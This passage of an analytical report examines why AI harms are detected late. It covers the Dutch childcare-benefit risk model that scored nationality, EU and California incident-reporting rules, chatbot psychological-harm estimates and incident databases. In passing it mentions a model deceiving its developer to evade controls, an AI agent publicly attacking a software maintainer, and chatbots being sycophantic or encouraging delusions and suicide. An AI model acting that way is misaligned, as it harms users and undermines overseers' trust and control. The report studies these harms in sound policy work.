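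Some officials also used nationality without the model. A special team investigated groups of parents connected to suspect childcare agencies. The model did not select these cases, though staff sometimes looked up its scores. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The officials' own scan found no link between nationality and abuse.

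Nobody has established how many families the model harmed, but its timing and scale suggest that it caused only part of the damage. *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), the written statement of a former head of the tax service, places many parents' problems between 2010 and 2015, a period that began before the model existed. One employee told the regulator that officials checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. If they did so every month, they checked about 3,100 between March 2016 and October 2018. The true number may be higher, because the office also said that officials checked, in principle, every application with a score above 0.8. By comparison, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the benefits system by June 2021.

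The model made foreign parents more likely to face the repayment rules. Under milder rules, a parent selected wrongly would have faced only a late payment and some paperwork. Without the model, the same rules would still have ruined families, but the burden might have fallen less heavily on foreigners.

### Who could see what

Parents whom the model selected received a request for documents that did not mention a risk score. Those who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The officials handling their cases couldn't have told them much, because the software did not show which indicators had raised the score. So even an official who did not defer to the score had no way to notice that citizenship was part of it.

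A parent who objected could therefore argue only about the signature or the invoice, and a judge ruled on that. Even a thousand such objections would look like separate disputes about paperwork. To see a pattern, someone had to compare selected families with unselected ones or read the scorecard, and only the tax service could do either.

Outsiders who looked for a pattern had to work with incomplete files. The parliamentary committee found that ministries had often supplied information late, in part or not at all when answering members of parliament, responding to freedom-of-information requests and providing files for court cases. In several instances, they did so to get a legal or political outcome they wanted. Dutch News' *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021) reports similar criticism of a culture of withholding information.

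Data protection law did little to help the selected families. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, but mainly when the decision is fully automated. Amnesty International points out that parents whom the software approved automatically had this right, while parents whose applications went to an official did not. This may change, because the state's lawyers advised the finance ministry in 2024 that automated selection for a check could itself probably count as automated decision-making.

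### Signals from 2013 to 2021

Evidence of harsh treatment and evidence of discrimination reached different people at different times.

| Date | Signal | Who had the information | Why it did not lead to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Officials warn that full repayment punishes unwitting parents severely, and letters reach the social affairs minister | The ministries | Responsibility was divided, and courts upheld the practice |
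| April and July 2017 | Two tips tell the regulator that the office selects parents by nationality | The tax service | It denied this |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families | The ombudsman and the ministries | The government treated it as an isolated case |
| February to December 2018 | The ombudsman investigates the risk profiles, then stops | The benefits office | Its answers did not reveal the indicator |
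| May 2019 | Journalists report the use of nationality in fraud checks | The tax service and, in part, the regulator | The regulator was still investigating |
| July 2020 | The regulator publishes its findings | The public | The indicator was already gone, but families still needed redress |
| December 2020 | The parliamentary committee reports | The public | Nationality in risk profiles was outside its remit |
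| January 2021 | The government resigns and admits unequal selection | The public | Compensation was slow |

In July 2017, the tax service wrote to the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. This denial caused the longest measurable delay. When investigators visited the benefits office in April 2019, its director conceded that the denial was incorrect or incomplete. The investigators could then read the scorecards and examine the systems themselves. In January 2020, those systems still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens.

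The office told the ombudsman that a second nationality or a migration background was not a reason for selection. This was correct about second nationality, but the model was using citizenship at the time or had used it shortly before. An overseer who asks about the wrong variable can get a true answer and still miss the discrimination. Requesting the complete scorecard would have avoided this problem.

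In a 2017 report, the ombudsman advised the government to compensate families involved in a single fraud investigation. The report was not about the model, but it could have prompted a wider search for harm. The advice was not binding, and the government believed that the families' problems had already been solved. Reports published in March 2020 showed that the same problems went well beyond that investigation.

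Lawyers, whistle-blowers and journalists kept raising the alarm. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) describes reports by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw that led members of parliament to demand answers. The regulator sent the finance ministry more questions on 8 July 2019. The ministry replied on 20 September with an apology for the delay (Ministerie van Financiën's *Uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019)). By then an employee had deleted some of the evidence, the results of searches by nationality, and gave data protection law as the reason.

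The first signal came at onset, because the scorecard listed citizenship. Recognition is harder to date, because the director conceded the facts in April 2019 but the cabinet did not admit until January 2021 that foreign and dual nationals had been more likely to be investigated. Measured to that admission, the detection delay was about eight years from 2013, or almost five from the first surviving record. Unusually, the correction to the model came before recognition.

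Compensating the families took much longer. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 about 19,000 parents had been paid, and in October the responsible state secretary warned that settling all the claims could still take a very long time. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination itself. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). A later fine of €3.7 million concerned a separate list of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

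### How selection can confirm itself

The office's own results could have made the model look right. Suppose one in ten applicants makes an error, whatever their citizenship, and the office checks foreign applicants four times as often as Dutch ones. If it finds every error in the applications it checks, it will record errors for four times as large a share of foreign applicants as of Dutch ones.

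| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications with an error | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| Applications checked | 400 (5%) | 400 (20%) |
| Errors found | 40 | 40 |
| Errors found per 1,000 applications | 5 | 20 |

The records show four times as many errors per application among foreigners only because the office checked their applications four times as often. If the office divides next year's checks according to these records, it will again check foreigners four times as often and find four times as many errors. If it had started with a ratio of two or ten, the records would have confirmed that ratio instead.

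A model can learn this false pattern if its trainers count unchecked applications as correct, because foreign citizenship then looks like a strong predictor of error. If they use only checked applications, the error rate is 10% in both groups, so citizenship doesn't help predict errors. Even then, officials could create a difference by judging one group more strictly.

It is unclear how the office labelled unchecked applications, so this loop may not have operated in the real model. If it did, it eventually ended when retraining removed the indicator. The tax service says this happened because public information and a better application form had reduced the number of errors.

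The amount of money recovered was another misleading measure of the office's success. The tax service had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough to cover its costs. A wrongful demand for €9,600 counted as much towards that target as a justified demand for the same amount, and more than a justified demand for €96.

### What would have exposed the indicator sooner

Unlike the lender, which was missing repayment outcomes, the benefits office could check any application. To test whether foreign applicants made errors twice as often, say 20% against 10%, it would have needed to check about 200 randomly chosen applications from each group. At 100 checks a month, those 400 checks would take four months. Random sampling also means checking some blameless parents, which is a small burden only if the penalties for minor errors are proportionate.

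But a random sample shows only whether citizenship predicts errors, not whether the state may use it as a risk indicator. The regulator's legal objection would have stood even if citizenship had predicted errors.

Telling applicants why they were selected would have raised that question much sooner. If a single request for documents had stated that software chose the application, and that the largest contributions to its score were the distance to the childcare centre and the lack of Dutch citizenship, a lawyer would have had a case. Nobody would have needed statistics, because the discriminatory rule was written into the scorecard. The health-care risk score, by contrast, did not use race, so a list of its inputs would have revealed nothing about its bias.

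A public register could have had the same effect without a parent having to complain. Amnesty International wants registers to include each system's purpose, design assumptions, training data and accuracy, how officials use its predictions, the risks its operators have identified, and how people can seek redress. An entry listing the model's indicators could have exposed the problem in 2013, but not one describing the model only as something that "estimates the risk of an incorrect application".

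Amnesty also proposes a mandatory human rights assessment before and during use. This would have required someone to ask why citizenship was on the list of indicators. The assessment's value depends on who conducts it, because the people who chose that indicator evidently saw no problem with it.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

The usual objection is that fraudsters will adapt. If they know that a long distance between home and childcare raises the score, they can invent a childcare place nearby. This concern is reasonable for indicators that are easy to fake, and for the exact points and cut-offs.

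The argument that secrecy stops fraudsters from evading checks has little force for citizenship, which an applicant can't change to avoid a check. It also doesn't justify withholding a scorecard from a regulator or a court, since either can examine it without publishing it. An office can also tell a parent why it selected her once the check has begun. Fraudsters could still work out the rules from many such explanations, but if some checks were random, they couldn't eliminate the risk of being selected.

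The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, so the objection is also wrong that it detected fraud. Many errors are honest, and parents who know what commonly goes wrong can avoid them. The tax service itself credits public information with reducing errors. Disclosing which kinds of data the model used, while keeping its exact weights confidential, would therefore still protect most of what secrecy can legitimately protect.

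### What the Netherlands has changed

By August 2021 the government had an assessment framework for algorithms, a human rights impact assessment and a guide to non-discriminatory AI, all voluntary. Amsterdam had started its own algorithm register. The national government opened one in December 2022 but did not make entries compulsory, so an office can leave out a system that it does not see as a problem or does not want to discuss.

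Later findings give little reason to think that these measures were enough. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) covers a second parliamentary inquiry, which warned that the same thing could happen again. The government did not respond in substance until December 2024, more than nine months later (Dutch government, 2024). Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes another discriminatory algorithm, at the Dutch student finance agency, and criticises the lack of proactive oversight.

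The tax service came under scrutiny again in 2025. In *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom cites press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the service's algorithms illegal. The tax service called that conclusion exaggerated, because the regulator's letter had expressed doubts about the algorithms' legality. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

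These cases could mean that discrimination continues, that overseers have become better at finding it, or both. Researchers would need to know when problems began and when they were recognized, in systems with and without registers and notices, to tell whether these measures shorten the detection delay. Counting register entries is easier, but the count can grow even if the register omits the most important indicator.

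## Incident-reporting rules and harms with no single date

If companies had to report when each failure began and when they recognised it, researchers could compare detection delays across many systems. The European Union and California have made some incident reports compulsory. Their rules suit a failure that happens on a particular day and hurts identifiable people, but are much less suited to the harm a chatbot may do by slightly worsening many users' state of mind over many months.

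### What companies must report

The EU AI Act places most duties on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and fewer on deployers, which use it. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act specifies no method for this analysis. A provider could therefore monitor its credit model without ever computing a fairness gap.

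Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 places a similar duty on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The table draws on Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of definitions and deadlines.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk |
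| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware of the incident | When the developer discovers the incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National authority | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

The EU deadlines are upper limits, and a provider must report sooner if it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the core of these rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate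 duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

Discrimination by a lender or an employer would normally come under the clause on fundamental rights. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) consider this clause hard to apply. A company would have to list all the relevant legal duties, decide what would breach each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. The hypothetical lender can calculate that its model flags 20% of good borrowers in one group and 8.9% in the other, but it cannot tell from the clause whether that gap is a reportable incident.

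### The time before the clock starts

A reporting deadline that starts when someone becomes aware of a failure cannot make them notice it sooner. In the earlier example, the lender's income figures were wrong from 1 March, and the head of lending accepted this on 20 May. If the resulting refusals counted as a serious incident, a 15-day deadline would expire on 4 June, two days after the repair. A two-day deadline would require a report by 22 May, but the detection delay would still be 80 days.

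The meaning of "aware" could matter more than the number of days allowed for reporting. If an authority decided that the lender became aware on 8 March, when its logs showed an unusually low approval rate, the report would be due on 23 March. This strict reading would give companies a reason to investigate early signals, but it would also produce many reports of harmless changes. A lenient reading rewards companies for not looking closely. The monitoring duty in Article 72 therefore matters more for detection than the reporting deadline.

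Reports can still shorten the delay for others. If one lender reported the supplier's switch to after-tax income, other customers of that supplier could check their own data the same day, but only if they heard about it. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that SB 53 doesn't require publication either.

Gomez and colleagues make a better case for compulsory reporting. For most types of incident, the developer is almost the only one who can see the early signs and has the least reason to report them. The people who could judge the harm usually can't see what caused it.

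### Ten incidents and eight criteria

To find out whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch, Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of eight and applied it to ten incidents. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Is the event dangerous enough to escalate before anyone is hurt, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights?
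4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe, meaning at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If little harm occurred, was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

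The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they only need to share information or offer support, and "discard" otherwise. For each incident, the team asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see which changes would alter the outcome.

| Outcome | Incidents |
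|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage with the help of Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian effort to plant disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

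The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of events, and were harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm. When the team applied the scale's numerical descriptions, both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any. The scale has no way to add up categories, so the assessors evidently used their judgment to escalate both.

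The researchers tested their own criteria and had no independent list of correct outcomes to compare them with, so the test is better evidence of where such rules become hard to apply than of how often they fail. It also contains no information about detection delay. The researchers considered 27 possible criteria and rejected detection time because it depends on the monitoring, not the incident. That is reasonable for deciding how urgent an incident is, but a harm that went unnoticed for three years has probably affected more people than the first report describes.

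### Why small harms do not add up

At the peak of the Grok incident, users produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might have a severity of 2 or 3, while the set would reach 4 or 5. An authority that assessed each image separately against a threshold of 4 would discard all 6,700.

SB 53 has the same problem at a larger scale. Its definition of a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". It has no provision for adding up incidents, so sixty deaths in sixty separate events would not meet the threshold, even if the same fault contributed to all of them.

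Reporting rules can count related incidents together, as European financial rules do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Its reporting thresholds include effects on more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users, and a duration of more than 24 hours.

But an authority can only combine incidents it knows about. If companies report only serious incidents, the minor ones that would form a pattern stay in the companies' own files or go unrecorded. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal to make companies report every incident and near miss, which would help but could give authorities more reports than they can handle. Companies could instead count minor incidents by type and report the totals each month, which would take less work.

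### Psychological harm from chatbots

In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for users of different ages.

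A court can examine one death because there is a person, a date and often a record of the person's conversations with a chatbot. It is much harder to establish what happened to a user who became slightly more isolated over a year of chatting. That harm has no single date, unlike OpenAI's rollback of its sycophantic update in April 2025, and nobody can tell from one conversation whether the user would have felt the same without the chatbot.

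The best public figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the roughly 850 million weekly users that ChatGPT had by December, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. These people were in distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them and may have helped many of them. Gomez and colleagues cite a lower figure of 0.07%, or about 500,000 people, which they describe as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation. A category that broad is unlikely to be smaller than suicidal planning alone, so the lower figure probably covers only psychosis and mania.

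Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged an American user or failed to discourage them. They estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied OpenAI's 0.15% to each month's figure. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesirable responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

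| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The total number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds, even though the risk per conversation fell by almost half. A yearly total also doesn't show when the change happened. Applying the same assumptions month by month gives roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December.

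These totals could be far off. OpenAI measured the undesirable responses on especially challenging conversations, so the rate in ordinary ones was probably lower. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They argue that the trend is more reliable than the totals, because a constant error affects both years equally. This is true of some errors, but the 0.15% comes from a single estimate in late 2025, so the calculation could not show whether the share of users in distress had doubled since early 2024. Even for the trend, their model gives only a 59% probability that use grew while the risk per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the evidence is too uncertain to classify.

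### Tolerances for a continuing harm

Gomez and colleagues call a harm like this a standing condition, because it continues at a low level across a large population and has no clear beginning or end. An ordinary alarm does not suit such a harm, because an alarm that fires whenever harm exists in several countries will fire every day for a chatbot used worldwide, while one that ignores continuing harm will never fire.

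They propose monitoring changes in the harm instead. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month, compare them with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

1. **Agree on categories.** OpenAI counts users with signs of particular crises. Anthropic has counted conversations with "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. Nobody can add these figures together or compare them.
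2. **Measure continuously.** The published figures come from occasional research, so they cannot show a rise between two studies.
3. **Set tolerances.** A company would have to report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase, or a rate above a fixed limit.

Nobody has tried the proposal yet, but some of its difficulties are predictable. If software scans every conversation and flags 1.3 million users a week, random variation would typically move the count by only about 0.1%, too little to be a problem. The tolerance therefore has to depend on how large a rise matters.

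Changes to the software that flags users are a bigger problem. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The measured rate will be 0.17%. If an update makes the classifier wrongly flag 0.10% instead, the measured rate will rise to 0.22%, an increase of nearly 30%, even though no more users are in crisis. To tell whether a change in the rate comes from the software or from the users, the company could run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations before switching.

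The choice of baseline also affects what gets reported. If the rate rises by 3% a quarter and the company compares each quarter with the previous one, a 10% tolerance will never trigger a report, even though the rate doubles in six years. A comparison with a fixed starting point would trigger one after four quarters. But it would still treat the original level of harm as normal, so it would miss a harm that was there from the start, like the bias in the health-care risk score. Only the fixed limit in the third step would catch that kind of harm, and somebody would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

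### Why news reports favour sudden events

Without compulsory public reports, researchers rely on databases that collect incidents mainly from the news. Journalists usually need an occasion, such as a death, a lawsuit or a leaked document, to write about a harm. Mengesha and colleagues say that, as a result, the databases overrepresent dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that are chronic or widely spread.

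Incident databases can also miss slow harms because of how they define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two databases that both define an incident as a single event. One of them, the AIAAIC repository, requires the event to be "sudden". Malicious use, much of it involving deepfakes, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, and most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. Li and colleagues warn that slower harms, such as psychological dependence and isolation, may fall mainly on users and would rarely appear in such records. A regulator who relied on these counts could therefore underestimate the risk to users.

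When a slow harm does enter a database, it is often recorded under the date of an announcement. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The entries they found described two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users and the other about chatbot characters that promote harm. On a chart of the database, the harm would wrongly appear to begin when OpenAI published its estimate.

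A rise in reported incidents could come from more harm per use, more use, or more reporters interested in AI.

### What the dates in incident records mean

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to assign dates to AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They could determine when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901. For the other 865, they used the incident's listed date in a database.

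Among incidents with both dates known, the listed date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from five to 485 days. These gaps do not measure the typical detection delay, because the listed date is not the day the company recognised the failure. The company may have known for months before a journalist did, or it may have denied the problem long afterwards.

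Rounding also distorts the figure. If the researchers knew only the year in which a harm began, they dated it to 1 January. An incident that began in October and entered a database on 1 November would have a gap of 304 days instead of about a month. On the other hand, the 117-day figure excludes harms that nobody has noticed yet and incidents without a known start, which probably include many slow harms.

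The choice of date can change a study's conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before it caused an incident. When they used the listed date for every incident, 106 more incidents seemed to have had such a warning, because the companies had published the warnings after the harm began but before the listed date.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their SEC filings. They may have reported others to different regulators, since those reports are often confidential. SEC filings also exist to inform investors, so a company may leave out an incident that is unlikely to cost it much. The filings never mentioned the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, compared with 98% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.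 This difference fits the investor explanation, because harms that affect everyone a little seldom lead to a lawsuit that would worry shareholders.

### Thirty-six public failures

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 36 real incidents and examines how the failures came to light, drawing on court documents, regulators' files, company accounts, research papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

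| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |
| All | 36 | 53% | 72 hours |

The order is plausible because a crashed server produces errors at once, while a faulty test can keep giving good results for months. The exact figures are much less reliable. Evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition, so their 100% rate follows from that definition. Excluding them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

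The times also conflict with one of the paper's definitions. Bajaj at first describes a silent failure as one that people discover after weeks or months. If all 19 silent failures among the 36 incidents had taken that long to discover, the median for all 36 would also be weeks or more, but it is three days. People must therefore have discovered some of the silent failures within days.

Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer agreed on the type of failure for all 20 incidents in a sample, but did not check whether the failures were silent or how long detection took. The set also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved ordinary accounting software, not AI.

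The selection could bias the result in either direction. A server fault that engineers repair in ten minutes rarely ends up in court, and leaving out such faults makes silent failures look more common. A failure that nobody discovers cannot enter the set, which makes silent failures look rarer. The 53% shows that silent failures make up a substantial part of the public record, but it is not an estimate of their share of all AI failures.

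### Ethics measures that stop at one date

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to measure the harms that news reports miss. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and other ethical principles from 257 papers. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, with the partial exception of a few that tracked energy use or carbon emissions over time.

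The measures also tend to leave out the effects on people. For example, one counts how often a language model completes a sentence with offensive words. That may reveal a hazard, but not what happens to someone who talks to the model every day for a year. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm users later experienced.

The review's main database search ended in August 2023, so the review does not cover newer work such as the ten-year study of surgical risk models. A measure can be suitable for monitoring even if its paper does not mention monitoring. For example, a hospital can compute a fairness gap every quarter as easily as once, if it has enough cases. But only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed a suitable threshold. To use a measure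 without a criterion as an alarm, an organisation would have to decide for itself how bad a result must be before anyone has to act.
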